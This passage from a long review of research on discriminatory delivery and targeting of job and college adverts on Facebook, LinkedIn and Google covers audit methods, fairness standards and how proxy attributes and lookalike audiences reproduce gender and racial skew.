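Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because an advertiser with a single picture of a single driver has to show either a man or a woman. Of those advertisers, 76% showed a man. About half would have done so if they had tossed a coin, and about 92% if they had picked a real driver at random. The advertisers with the most pictures also showed a more even gender mix than the occupations themselves have. Among those with at least 15 different pictures, including at least five with people, 83% of the truck-driver pictures with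 people showed men and 71% of the nurse pictures showed women.

Whether these pictures are unfair therefore depends on the benchmark, and Nagaraj Rao and Korolova do not choose one. They ask whether a company with 20 pictures of truck drivers should be allowed to show a woman in only one of them, which would roughly match women's share of truck drivers.

The study also compared the people pictured in adverts from 15 large recruiters, including Uber, Instacart and the New York police, with the US workforce in the same occupations. Eight recruiters pictured a larger share of Black people, one pictured a smaller share, and the other six were too close to call. Ten pictured a larger share of women and four a smaller share. These figures count everyone in a picture, including customers, so they only roughly show whom the recruiters presented as workers.

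An advertiser can change its pictures quickly. In 2021, 28% of the people pictured in technician adverts from the job site Monster were women and 21% were Black, while in its adverts for engineers and security officers, close to half were women and close to half were Black. A year later, most of Monster's adverts used the same picture of a mixed group, and for all three jobs about 66% of the people pictured were women and about 42% were Black.

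### From the mix of pictures to the mix of viewers

Meta's library did not report who had seen these adverts, so Nagaraj Rao and Korolova estimated the effect from Kaplan and colleagues' lumber test, where the audience was 72% white for the white man's picture and 45% white for the Black man's. Suppose an employer runs 100 such adverts, of which 51 picture white men and 49 picture Black men, and each reaches the same number of people:

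white share of the audience = 0.51 × 72% + 0.49 × 45% = 58.77%

The other 41.23% of the audience is Black, so a gap of two percentage points in the pictures goes with a gap of 17.5 points in the audience. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova call this algorithmic amplification. But they mention in a footnote that an employer that pictured equal numbers of white and Black men would still reach an audience that was 58.5% white, so the unequal pictures add only 0.27 points to the white share. Nearly all of the audience gap arises because the white man's picture skewed the audience much further towards white people than the Black man's picture did towards Black people.

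| Share of adverts picturing a white man | White share of the audience |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 18.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 58.5% |
| 51% | 58.8% |
| 67% | 63% |
| 100% | 72% |

On these figures, an employer would need to show Black men in more than four-fifths of its adverts to reach an even audience. But the lumber job was an extreme case, and the average effect across the eleven jobs Kaplan and colleagues studied was much smaller.

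This calculation also concerns race, while Nagaraj Rao and Korolova's main survey concerns gender. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, picturing a woman in a job advert did not systematically change the share of women who saw it. Picturing only men in truck-driver adverts may therefore have little effect on how many women Facebook shows the adverts to. But Nagaraj Rao and Korolova cite research in which job seekers treated the people pictured as a clue to who works there, so the pictures could still put off the women who do see the adverts.

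### How readers respond to wording

Job seekers can find similar clues in the text. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) counted words associated with stereotypes of men, such as "competitive" and "leader", and of women, such as "support" and "understand". Their first sample was 493 adverts from two Canadian job sites. In adverts for mostly male occupations, such as plumbing and engineering, 0.97% of the words were masculine, compared with 0.70% in adverts for mostly female ones. In a 300-word advert, that is about three masculine words compared with two. Feminine words were about equally common in both groups. A second sample, of 3,640 adverts for student placements, had the same pattern.

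The researchers then wrote masculine and feminine versions of adverts for six jobs. The masculine advert for a nurse described an employer "determined to deliver superior medical treatment", and the feminine one an employer "committed to providing top quality health care". In one experiment, 96 students rated the jobs' appeal from 1 to 7. Women gave the masculine versions an average of 4.16 and the feminine versions 4.50. Men gave the masculine versions 4.61 and the feminine versions 4.22, but that difference could have been due to chance.

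In another experiment, 118 women each read one version of an advert for an estate agent. Those who read the masculine wording rated the job at 3.86, compared with 4.34 for those who read the feminine wording. Women who read the masculine version also expected to fit in less well, but rated their own ability to do the job almost the same. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that masculine wording puts women off by suggesting that they would not belong, rather than by making the job sound too hard.

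The participants were students who rated invented jobs and did not have to decide whether to apply. The experimental adverts were also far more gendered than real ones. On average, masculine words made up 8.4% of the text in the masculine versions, more than eight times their share in real adverts for mostly male jobs. An employer that removes one or two such words from a normal advert would probably see a much smaller effect.

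Later research suggests that the effect of gendered wording is small or depends on the employer. Seong and Parker (2023), in *Does gendered wording in job advertisements deter women from joining start-ups*, repeated the experiment and found the effect for start-ups but not for established firms. Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, studied real behaviour on a North American recruiting site. Their data covered almost 300,000 vacancies and more than 485,000 job seekers, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*. Women were slightly more likely to respond to vacancies with more feminine wording, but the difference was too small to matter in practice.

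Castilla and Rho then ran an experiment on 2,500 job seekers, which WIA Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little* (2023) describes. They randomly varied whether the wording was masculine, feminine or neutral, and whether the recruiter was a man, a woman or unidentified. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender made a statistically significant difference to how likely women were to apply.

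Joyce He and Sonia Kang found a larger effect at a Canadian investment firm that let them rewrite an advert for an entry-level job. They replaced gendered words with neutral ones, for example changing "entrepreneurial" to "willing to pursue new and creative ideas". According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads*, the proportion of women among applicants rose by 4%, and more men applied too. The study compared 22 months with the old advert to 10 months with the new one, so changes in the job market could account for some of the increase. The research later appeared as He and Kang (2025), *Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity*. The researchers chose neutral words over feminine ones partly because feminine wording could lead recruiters to penalise women who do not come across as feminine, a risk that Gaucher and colleagues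 had also raised.

Job titles may matter more than adjectives in languages with gendered nouns. German employers can use a masculine title to mean any worker, or a form that explicitly includes women. Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, tested both forms in a large experiment on a German job site. The inclusive titles raised women's applications for business and management jobs by about 50%, and men's applications did not fall. Women also clicked on those adverts more often, so the title affected them before they read the full description.

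Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, randomly assigned gender-neutral language to adverts on a Spanish-language site for technology jobs, and the neutral adverts attracted more women. They also studied spillovers between adverts. If an employer rewrites only some of its adverts, the new versions could draw women away from its other vacancies without increasing the total number who apply.

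### How wording affects delivery

Readers can respond to an inclusive title only if the platform shows them the advert. AlgorithmWatch used the masculine form of the job title in all its main tests. Its German advert for truck drivers reached mostly men, but its German advert for childcare workers, which ran at the same time, reached 6,456 women and 258 men (96% women). Facebook was evidently not choosing the audience by the grammatical gender of the title.

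The journalists then tried to change who saw a truck-driving advert in France. They ran one version with *chauffeur·se*, a spelling that covers both men and women, and another with the feminine *chauffeuse*. Other versions replaced the picture of a truck with one of a country road or cosmetics. They concluded from the proportions of men and women each version reached that Facebook had relied mostly on the picture to decide who saw the advert, as Ali and colleagues had found with their own adverts.

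The smaller gaps on Google followed no consistent pattern. Google showed the German truck-driver advert to a higher proportion of women than any other advert. The journalists had to set their bids by hand on Google, so these results are not directly comparable with Facebook's.

Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2018), in *STEM and teens*, tested an explicit appeal to women. In March 2017 they advertised a French computer science school on a social network to pupils aged 16 to 19 at 101 high schools. Each high school had a separate campaign with a budget of €2 a day. All the adverts had the same picture. At 52 randomly chosen schools, the text gave graduates' average annual salary as €41,400. At the other 49, it gave the same salary "for women". The researchers paid for views rather than clicks.

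The table gives the average number of showings per day to each group at a school.

| | Neutral salary line | "For women" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 16–17 | 115 | 96 | −16% |
| Boys aged 16–17 | 130 | 120 | −8% |
| Girls aged 18–19 | 342 | 290 | −15% |
| Boys aged 18–19 | 391 | 308 | −21% |

The advert that mentioned women got fewer showings among both girls and boys. Among 18- and 19-year-olds, the girls' share of showings rose from 47% to 48%, but only because showings to boys fell even more. Among the younger pupils, the girls' share fell from 47% to 44%.

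Across both versions, girls received about 12% fewer showings than boys, though each showing cost almost the same. The platform reached about 47 girls and 47 boys a day, so the gap came from girls seeing the advert less often, which is a milder problem than girls never seeing it.

The drop in total showings is less certain than it looks. Cecere and colleagues assigned the wording to 101 schools but analysed 5,333 daily records as if they were independent, which overstates the precision. The schools with the "for women" version also had about 7% fewer pupils on average. The drop disappeared when the researchers limited the analysis to the roughly half of records that had complete school data.

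The published version of the research, *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias* (Cecere, Jean and colleagues, 2024), reports two field tests. A message aimed at women again tended to reduce the gender gap in delivery, but it also reduced the advert's overall visibility. Text length also mattered, so part of the drop in visibility may be due to the extra words "for women" in the salary line.

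### Does an advert for an under-represented group reach it?

Picturing a Black person in a job advert seems to help it reach Black jobseekers in the United States. In Kaplan and colleagues' job adverts, such pictures raised the Black share of the audience. Meta's VRS may have reduced this effect since then, which would make it harder for employers to reach Black people this way but would also reduce the harm done by all-white pictures.

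The evidence for women is less encouraging. Kaplan and colleagues had a null result for pictures of women. I'MTech's *Social media* describes a Snapchat test in which Cecere and colleagues, working with Catherine Tucker, advertised an engineering school in France's major cities. They used four photographs: a man from behind in a T-shirt with a message for men, a woman in a T-shirt with a message for women, and a copy of each with the head cropped out. Snapchat showed the full picture of the man most often and the full picture of the woman least often.

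Cecere attributes this to early results in Paris, where the man's picture drew the most visits to the school's website on the first day. Snapchat then favoured that picture in the other cities too. An advert designed for women could therefore be shown less across the country because of first-day clicks in a single city.

If an inclusive title makes women click more, as in the German job-site experiment, a platform that optimises for clicks should raise its estimate of how likely women are to click, and could then show the advert to more of them. But Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on the 2019 Facebook experiments with Ali, told AlgorithmWatch that the gender mix of an advert's audience changed little while the advert ran. He said that the system "predicts that the past will repeat". If so, higher click rates among women would do little to change who sees that advert, though they might help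 similar adverts reach more women later.

An employer that wants applications can accept fewer showings to women if the women who see the advert respond more often. In the French school trial, the "for women" version reduced showings to girls by about 15%, so their response rate would have had to rise by about 18% to make up for it. Cecere and colleagues found no sign of such a rise. A 50% increase, like the one in women's applications on the German job site, would leave the employer with over a quarter more female applicants despite the lost showings. The 50% figure comes from a site where people were already looking for work, and nobody appears to have tested the same titles in a social network's advert auction while also counting applications.

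## Do qualifications or interest explain the difference?

A platform can defend the uneven audiences for its job adverts by pointing out that men and women often train for different occupations and may want different jobs. Most US nurses are women, so a system that showed a nursing vacancy only to trained nurses would reach mostly women without treating any nurse unfairly. On this argument, an even audience would bring employers fewer applicants for their money and show more people adverts for work they can't do or don't want.

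Imana and colleagues note in their 2021 audit that US employment law lets employers prefer people who meet a job's genuine requirements, and that a platform could use this exception to defend skewed delivery. The eleven-job experiment could not show whether qualifications explained the skew, because its jobs, such as lumberjack and cashier, require different skills.

### The same job at two employers

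The paired vacancies that Imana and colleagues used to compare campaign objectives also control for qualifications, because both jobs in a pair need much the same skills. The researchers made the pictures and text as neutral as they could, spent $50 on each advert, and used lists of North Carolina voters as audiences, each about half women. The results below are for adverts set to reach likely applicants.

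| | Delivery driver | Software engineer | Sales associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer with fewer women | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) |
| Employer with more women | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |
| Facebook, Z in three runs | 14.3, 15.7, 15.2 | 13.8, 19.2, 12.5 | 13.0, 11.2, 22.8 |
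| Facebook, approximate gap in women's share | 21–23 points | 12–17 points | 20–39 points |
| LinkedIn, Z in three runs | 1.6, 0.5, 1.2 | 0.2, 0.5, 1.9 | 1.6, 2.2, 1.5 |

A Z score above 1.96 counts as significant here. The gaps are approximate because they are calculated from the Z scores and the numbers of impressions. On Facebook, the advert for the employer with more women on its staff or in its industry reached a higher share of women in all nine runs. The workforce figures are rough (the one for Domino's comes from a report on its UK stores), but they are used only to predict which advert will reach more women.

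Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for a driving job, and 800 of the men and 600 of the women have a licence. A platform that showed the job to everyone with a licence and no one else would reach an audience that was 57% men. That share would be the same for a Domino's advert and an Instacart advert, so any gap between them must come from something that differs between the adverts, such as the employer's name or the history of who has responded to each advert.

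This reasoning depends on the two jobs having the same requirements. Piotr Sapiezynski, who did not take part in this audit, said in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) that selling cars and selling jewellery might need different qualifications, but that delivering pizza and delivering groceries hardly differ. The driver adverts are therefore the strongest of the three cases. Imana and colleagues also checked whether keywords in the software job descriptions had caused the gap by running those adverts again with generic headlines, and got similar results.

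The design cannot detect a skew that affects both employers' adverts equally. If Facebook had shown both driving adverts to audiences that were 80% men, the gap between them would have been zero and the audit would have found no skew. The results may therefore understate how unevenly Facebook shows adverts for an occupation as a whole.

### Why the LinkedIn result is inconclusive

Eight of the nine LinkedIn runs produced no significant gap, and the ninth, for sales associates, only just passed the threshold. With nine tests at this level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result more than a third of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the sales associate gap. It describes the result as the opposite of what the researchers expected, but also reports that more women saw the jewellery advert, which is what they expected.

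The LinkedIn test was much less sensitive than the Facebook one. LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender, so the researchers adapted the regional method that Ali and colleagues had used for race. They targeted men in half of North Carolina's counties and women in the other half, so that a viewer's county indicated their gender. LinkedIn hides the location when a county has two or fewer viewers, which left 31% to 43% of each advert's impressions without a gender in the run that the paper breaks down. The LinkedIn adverts also received fewer impressions, 349 to 936 each, against 1,235 to 6,843 on Facebook.

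In that LinkedIn run, women received 49% of the Domino's impressions with a known location and 54% of the Instacart ones. This gap of about five points gives a Z of 1.6, which is below the significance threshold. The same gap would have given a Z of about 3.5, well above the threshold, if the pair had received as many impressions as it did on Facebook. The audit could therefore have missed a modest skew on LinkedIn.

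A skew on LinkedIn as large as Facebook's is very unlikely, because a gap of 20 points would have been clear even in these small samples. The jewellery advert reached a lower share of women than the car advert in the same run, 46% against 52%, which suggests that chance caused much of the variation. But the audit covered three occupations in one state in February 2021, and LinkedIn may treat other jobs differently.

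### Race and college adverts

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, applied the same idea to race. They advertised colleges because Black students make up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges but 14% at public ones. They matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online, part-time degrees and admitted roughly half or more of their applicants.

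| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

Between April 2023 and April 2024, the researchers ran each pair of education adverts on Meta's platform, targeting lists of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. They ran every test twice, swapping which regions stood for each race. The VRS does not cover education adverts, so these results come from Meta's ordinary delivery system without that correction.

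The first adverts showed only a campus or a logo. In all six tests, Black people made up a higher share of the audience for the for-profit college's advert than for the public college's. The difference was significant in five. The one that was not significant came from one of the two tests of American InterContinental and Fort Hays, the pair whose student bodies differ least.

The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own adverts, which mostly showed Black people at the for-profit colleges and white people at the public ones. The gap widened and was significant for all three pairs. In one comparison for Strayer and Colorado State, it grew from 7 to 11 percentage points. With as few as 1,500 viewers per advert, chance could move a gap by up to about four points, so that increase is not convincing by itself, but it is more credible because the other pairs changed in the same direction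 and Kaplan and colleagues had already found that the race of the person pictured affects who sees an advert.

Other tests used adverts for private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's advert was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's, and the gap was significant for two of the three universities tested.

Colleges are harder to match than delivery jobs because people may know one college's name better or have relatives who studied there. The researchers could reduce these differences, but not remove them, by choosing unselective colleges and advertising far from most of them. It is also less clear that seeing a college advert is a benefit. Imana and colleagues cite research in which students at for-profit colleges earned less and defaulted on loans more often than comparable students elsewhere. Seeing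 more of these adverts may therefore have harmed Black users, whereas women lose out when they see fewer adverts for a good job.

### Interest and the cost of equal delivery

Matching jobs on qualifications does not rule out differences in interest. Women might prefer delivering for Instacart to delivering for Domino's because of the hours or the customers, and a platform that predicted this correctly would produce the gap found in the audit. Facebook cited interest in its replies to both MIT Technology Review and Global Witness.

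Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, explain why even perfect predictions lead to unequal audiences when groups respond at different rates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online, and an employer can pay for 300 of them to see a warehouse job. Of these people, 200 men and 100 women would click, and the platform knows exactly who they are. The job requires a forklift licence, which 480 of the men and 320 of the women have, including everyone who would click. The table compares three ways of choosing the audience. Within each group, all three choose the people who would click before anyone else.

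| Rule | Men shown the job | Women shown the job | Clicks | Click rate, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery by predicted response | 200 | 100 | 300 | 100% / 100% |
| Equal chances for the equally qualified | 180 | 120 | 280 | 100% / 83% |
| Equal shares | 150 | 150 | 250 | 100% / 67% |

If the audience is split evenly between men and women, the employer gets 50 fewer clicks, because the platform has to replace 50 men who would click with 50 women who would not. The click rates for men and women also become unequal, so an employer could conclude that women were a poor audience, even though every interested woman had clicked.

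Baumann and colleagues simulated a platform to measure how much value it would lose under different rules for treating men and women equally. For each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the platform chose between a job advert and its best rival. It knew each person's chance of clicking and showed the job whenever that chance made it worth more than the rival. Men's chance of clicking averaged 4.8%. When women's averaged 0.5%, requiring the platform to show the job to equal shares of men and women cut the value it earned by 4%. Requiring equal click rates, or an equal chance of seeing the job among people who would click, cut it by about 0.01%.

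The 4% applies to an extreme case, in which men are almost ten times as likely to click as women. The cost also depends on the advert's popularity, and rose when the researchers made clicks more common. When they gave men and women the same chance of clicking but made the rival advert worth more for women, all the standards required the same correction, at the same cost. The standards therefore conflict only if the groups respond differently. Such a difference does not always favour men, since women clicked more often in the 191-country test.

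### Predictions made from past exposure

Facebook decides who sees an advert before they can express an interest in it. Ali and colleagues added pictures to adverts that users could not see, and these still changed who was shown the adverts. Korolova made the same objection to the interest defence in DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads*, saying that Facebook "has decided on behalf of the user" whether that person is likely to engage. She and her colleagues also argue that a group's past lack of interest in a kind of work is no reason to deny its members the chance to pursue it.

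A prediction can still be right, so the objection is strongest where the data behind the prediction are suspect. Employers could exclude women from job adverts on Facebook until March 2019, so the platform's records from those years contain few responses from women to some kinds of job. If Facebook trained its models on these records, they could have underestimated women's interest in those jobs because women had been excluded from the adverts. Imana and colleagues ran their job adverts less than two years after the change, but nobody outside Facebook knows how much of the older data it was still using.

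The college audit is based on a similar suspicion about race. For-profit colleges have a history of targeting minorities, so a Black user could get a high score for Strayer because the college had previously aimed its adverts at other Black people. Joachim Baumann, who led the simulation study, wrote a doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, that includes a classification of the feedback loops in which an algorithm's effects on its surroundings change its data and amplify a bias over time.

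Click rates from an ordinary campaign cannot show whether the predictions were right, because the platform has already chosen the people it predicts are most likely to click. In the warehouse example, men and women click at the same rate when the platform chooses viewers by predicted response, although twice as many men are interested. To measure interest, a platform could show an advert to a random sample of eligible people and compare how men and women respond. Meta and LinkedIn could run this test far more easily than outsiders.

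Pal and Susarla (2026) explain in *Algorithm or Creative?* that employers face the same problem when they test a new version of an advert against the original. If a picture of a woman brings more clicks than a picture of a man, viewers may like it more, or the platform may have shown it to more interested people. They propose adding a third version, in which users see the original advert but the algorithm receives the data of the new one. Any difference between the third version and the original is due to the algorithm, while any difference between the third version and the new advert is due to how people react to what they see.

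### Choosing a standard of fairness

Meta wrote in 2023 that even standards organisations had struggled to define what fairness should mean in a particular context, partly because the definitions contradict each other. When groups respond at different rates, a platform generally cannot satisfy every definition at once, so someone has to choose which one to use.

Equal shares is the easiest standard for outsiders to check, because they need to know only the make-up of the eligible and actual audiences. Meta's 2022 settlement uses a version of it. The standard protects women whose interest the platform has underestimated, but the platform may have to show the job to fewer interested men.

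Giving equally qualified people an equal chance of seeing an advert fits employment law better than equal shares, since it allows for real differences in training. But Facebook seldom knows who has a forklift licence, and an outside auditor knows even less. Imana and colleagues say they could not test this standard directly and used paired jobs as an indirect substitute. For work that needs no special training, the choice between the two standards hardly matters. If all 2,000 people in the warehouse example were qualified, 150 men and 150 women would see the job under either standard.

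Baumann and colleagues use the term "equality of opportunity" differently, to mean equal chances of seeing the advert for people who would click. Delivery by predicted response meets this standard in the example, because every man and woman who would click sees the job, even though the audience is still 67% men. But a platform can never observe whether people who did not see the advert would have clicked. Suppose 200 women would have clicked, but the platform identified only 100 of them. By its own estimates it would have reached all the interested women, when it had reached only half.

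Equal click rates can be checked from an advert's results, and in the simulation requiring them cost the platform almost nothing. But this standard allows whatever difference in interest the platform finds, and it would do little to help an employer that wants to attract more women.

The standards so far compare groups. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* compares individuals, as Dwork and Ilvento do. It gives the example of Alice and Bob, who are alike in most respects but see completely different adverts because a different advertiser bids slightly more for each of them. Treating similar people alike would help a woman who closely resembles the men who see a job advert, but someone has to decide which similarities count. If past browsing counts, the effects of earlier unequal delivery may look like real differences between people.

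The public may accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of fairness. Adverts for food benefits cost more to show to Spanish speakers than to English speakers, and Baumann and colleagues cite research that found broad support for putting fairness first in that case. Taxpayers might weigh this differently for a private employer, and the employer would want to know how many applicants it might lose.

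### When people see an advert but it does not help them

All these standards judge an advert by who sees it or who clicks. In *Beyond Distributive Justice*, Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough, because adverts also give people ideas they use to make sense of their lives. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's notion of hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts they need to understand their own experience.

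They describe two ways advert delivery can cause this harm. In hermeneutical deprivation, a group rarely sees a useful idea. For example, dementia campaigns aimed at older people may leave younger people with early symptoms unaware of the care available. In hermeneutical distortion, a group sees the same simplified message so often that it misleads them, as when adverts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) repeat checklists so broad that many people wrongly recognise themselves in them.

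To measure this, they add a person's chance of understanding the advert to the usual calculation. A platform meets their standard if it shows the advert to an equal share of each group and to an equal share of the people in each group who would understand it. Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and each group has an average 60% chance of understanding an advert. The platform shows it to 150 men with an 80% chance and 150 women with a 40% chance. It has shown the advert to equal shares of men and women, but has reached 120 of the 600 men who would understand it and only 60 of the 600 women.

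Their simulations also penalise the platform for withholding an advert, penalise it less for showing the advert to someone who does not understand it, and reward it for showing the advert to someone who does. At the weights they chose, these terms barely change who sees the advert. In one setting, a platform that counted only money would require a 15% chance of clicking, and the extra terms lower this to about 14% for someone with a 40% chance of understanding. Adding a fairness rule reduced the platform's total value by at most about 2%. Requiring equal chances for people who would click reduced it most, whereas in Baumann and colleagues' simulation requiring equal shares did. The two studies make different assumptions about the groups. Here the two groups, such as men and women, are equally likely to click but differ in what rival adverts are worth and in how well they understand the message.

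The evidence that such harms occur is weak. Quaresmini and colleagues use surveys about AIDS adverts from 1986 and 1987. People who had seen more of the campaign did not report steadily larger changes in behaviour, and those who found newspaper coverage too sensational worried less about the disease. The researchers accept that these are only correlations, and that people who were already unworried may have been more likely to call the coverage sensational.

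Quaresmini and colleagues leave job adverts to future work. The closest evidence on jobs is Gaucher and colleagues' experiment, in which women expected to fit in less well when an advert used masculine wording. Showing the advert equally to men and women would not solve that problem, so there is a case for judging what an advert conveys as well as who sees it. But those women understood the advert and thought it was meant for someone else, so a person's chance of understanding an advert may be the wrong measure for jobs. Platforms would also need to estimate that chance for each user, which Quaresmini and colleagues warn could lead to intrusive profiling.

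## What happens when targeting options are combined or removed?

In most of the earlier experiments, researchers kept the targeting open so that any skew had to come from delivery. An employer can also skew the eligible audience before the advert runs, without selecting a gender or race, by choosing interests, places or a list of names that stand in for them. Facebook has removed many targeting options since 2016, but researchers have repeatedly found that advertisers could build similar audiences from those that remained.

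### Removing the obvious options

In October 2016, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, bought an advert in Facebook's housing category that excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. Facebook told ProPublica that these "Ethnic Affinities" were not races, because it assigned them based on the pages and posts people had liked. It also said that advertisers had good reasons to exclude groups, such as leaving the Hispanic group out of an English campaign to compare the results with those of a Spanish one.

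Two weeks later, Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook would disable the tool for housing, employment and credit adverts. A year later, according to Fortune (2017), Facebook stopped all advertisers from excluding these groups, which it had renamed "multicultural affinity" segments, until it could better prevent misuse.

Employers could still exclude people by age and gender. ProPublica found job adverts that did so from well-known companies, including Uber and Verizon Wireless. Between 2016 and 2018, civil rights groups, a trade union and individual users brought five legal actions against Facebook over discriminatory advertising, including one about age and one about sex in job adverts. Facebook settled all five in March 2019. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented some of the complainants, published the terms in its *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and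 Facebook* (2019). Facebook agreed to create a separate system for housing, employment and credit adverts, without targeting by age, gender, multicultural affinity or US postal code (ZIP code). It also agreed to remove other options that appeared to relate to protected characteristics such as religion or disability.

### Judging an audience by who is in it

Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, had already argued that banning particular options would not work. They proposed ignoring how an advertiser had chosen its audience and measuring who was in it, using a number called the representation ratio:

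representation ratio = share of the group that the targeting includes / share of everyone else that the targeting includes

Among people to whom the advert is relevant, the ratio for women is the share of women the targeting includes divided by the share of men it includes. A ratio of 1 means that the targeting is as likely to include a relevant woman as a relevant man. Speicher and colleagues suggest treating a ratio above 1.25 or below 0.8 as discriminatory. They took this threshold from the "four-fifths rule", which US regulators use to spot hiring practices that select one group much less often than another.

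Women made up 90% of the US Facebook users interested in the magazine *Marie Claire*, but 54% of all US Facebook users. Targeting that interest therefore included women at about 7.7 times the rate of men [(90/54) / (10/46)].

Many options were also closely linked to race. Among North Carolina voters, the ratio for Black people was 7.06 for the "African American affinity" option that had caused the scandal, 6.44 for people Facebook classed as very liberal, and 4.91 for people interested in online games. An employer that had lost the affinity option could therefore have targeted very liberal people to much the same effect. Facebook's suggestions could also lead an advertiser towards more extreme options. Starting from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, Speicher and colleagues followed Facebook's suggestions to "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95% conservative.

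Advertisers can target by gender even more directly by uploading a list of people. Speicher and colleagues uploaded the names and contact details of 10,000 women from the voter records. Facebook matched about 7,000 of them to people it could show adverts to, and its own records classed 91% of those as women. The list had no gender column, so Facebook would have had trouble spotting that an advertiser was targeting women.

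The hardest part of applying the measure to jobs is deciding who an advert is relevant to. Speicher and colleagues assumed that this group had the same make-up as the population. In the previous section's warehouse example, 480 men and 320 women had a forklift licence. Targeting that reached half of the licensed men and half of the licensed women would have a ratio of 1.5 for men if everyone counted as relevant, and 1 if only licence holders did.

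### How mild skews add up

Speicher and colleagues tested options one at a time, but advertisers can require several at once. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women have a certain interest. The ratio for men is 1.2, which is within the threshold. If two more interests are equally common and all three are unrelated, the numbers change as follows:

| Interests required | Men | Women | Ratio for men |
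|---|---|---|---|
| One | 600 | 500 | 1.20 |
| Two | 360 | 250 | 1.44 |
| Three | 216 | 125 | 1.73 |

An employer that requires two of these interests exceeds the threshold, although each passes on its own.

Venkatadri and Mislove (2020), in *On the Potential for Discrimination via Composition*, looked for such combinations in the system Facebook built after the settlement. They used Facebook's audience size estimates to calculate the ratio for each of the system's 393 attributes and for thousands of combinations. The new system had no gender option, so they had to measure the gender mix through Facebook's ordinary advertising system.

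An interest in electrical engineering had a ratio of 3.71 for men, and an interest in cars had a ratio of 2.18. Targeting people with both interests gave a ratio of 12.43. The ratio would have been about 8.1 (3.71 × 2.18) if the interests had been unrelated among men and among women, but they were more closely linked among men. On a platform with equal numbers of men and women, targeting the engineering interest alone would give an audience that was 79% men, and adding cars would raise that to 93%. An employer hiring electrical engineers has a reason to target an interest in engineering, but an interest in cars doesn't show whether someone can do the job.

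The most extreme skews were larger when targeting required three attributes. Among the three-attribute combinations most skewed towards men, one in ten had a ratio of 19.77 or more, compared with 1.84 or more for one in ten single attributes.

Removing the most skewed attributes reduced the skew in combinations but did not eliminate it. When Venkatadri and Mislove dropped the tenth of attributes that leaned most towards men, some pairs of the remaining attributes still had ratios as high as 5.23. Pairs can be skewed even if a platform removes every skewed attribute. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women like cooking, and the same numbers like travel, but 400 of the men and 100 of the women like both. Each interest has a ratio of 1, but the eligible audience for an advert aimed at people with both is 80% men.

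An advertiser could find the most skewed combinations by searching for them. Randomly chosen pairs were only modestly more skewed than single attributes, so an employer that combines a few options without thinking about gender will usually do less harm than one that searches. The most skewed combinations also select small audiences. Half of the pairs most skewed towards women included fewer than 570,000 women, or about 0.5% of women on the platform. That is still large enough for an employer whose budget reaches only a few thousand people. Venkatadri and Mislove did not run any adverts, so they did not measure how often employers use such combinations.

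Google and LinkedIn had similar problems. LinkedIn's targeting attributes tended to lean towards men, and one in ten had a ratio of at least 2.09.

Facebook's later removals had the same weakness. In 2022, The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, found that Facebook had removed "BET" (Black Entertainment Television) from its interests but kept "BET Hip Hop Awards", although the two audiences overlapped by 99%. Facebook removed some of the remaining options after The Markup asked about them. Venkatadri and Mislove suggest that platforms should instead check the audience that an advertiser's combined choices produce, and review advertisers that repeatedly target skewed audiences.

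### Audiences copied from a list

Facebook also let advertisers upload a list of people, such as their customers, and found other users who resembled them, called a lookalike audience. Speicher and colleagues found that a list of 10,000 people of one race usually produced a skewed audience of millions.

Under the 2019 settlement, Facebook replaced this tool for job adverts with Special Ad Audiences. The new tool worked the same way but ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and whom they were interested in. It could still use their profession and field of study, which are closely linked to gender.

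*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared the two tools using lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men. The researchers had Facebook build a lookalike audience and a Special Ad Audience from each list, then ran the same advert for Google's search engine to both. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of viewers in the lookalike audience and 91.2% in the Special Ad Audience. When it contained only men, men made up more than 99% and more than 95% of viewers respectively. Facebook's software could evidently reconstruct most of the gender pattern from the information it still had.

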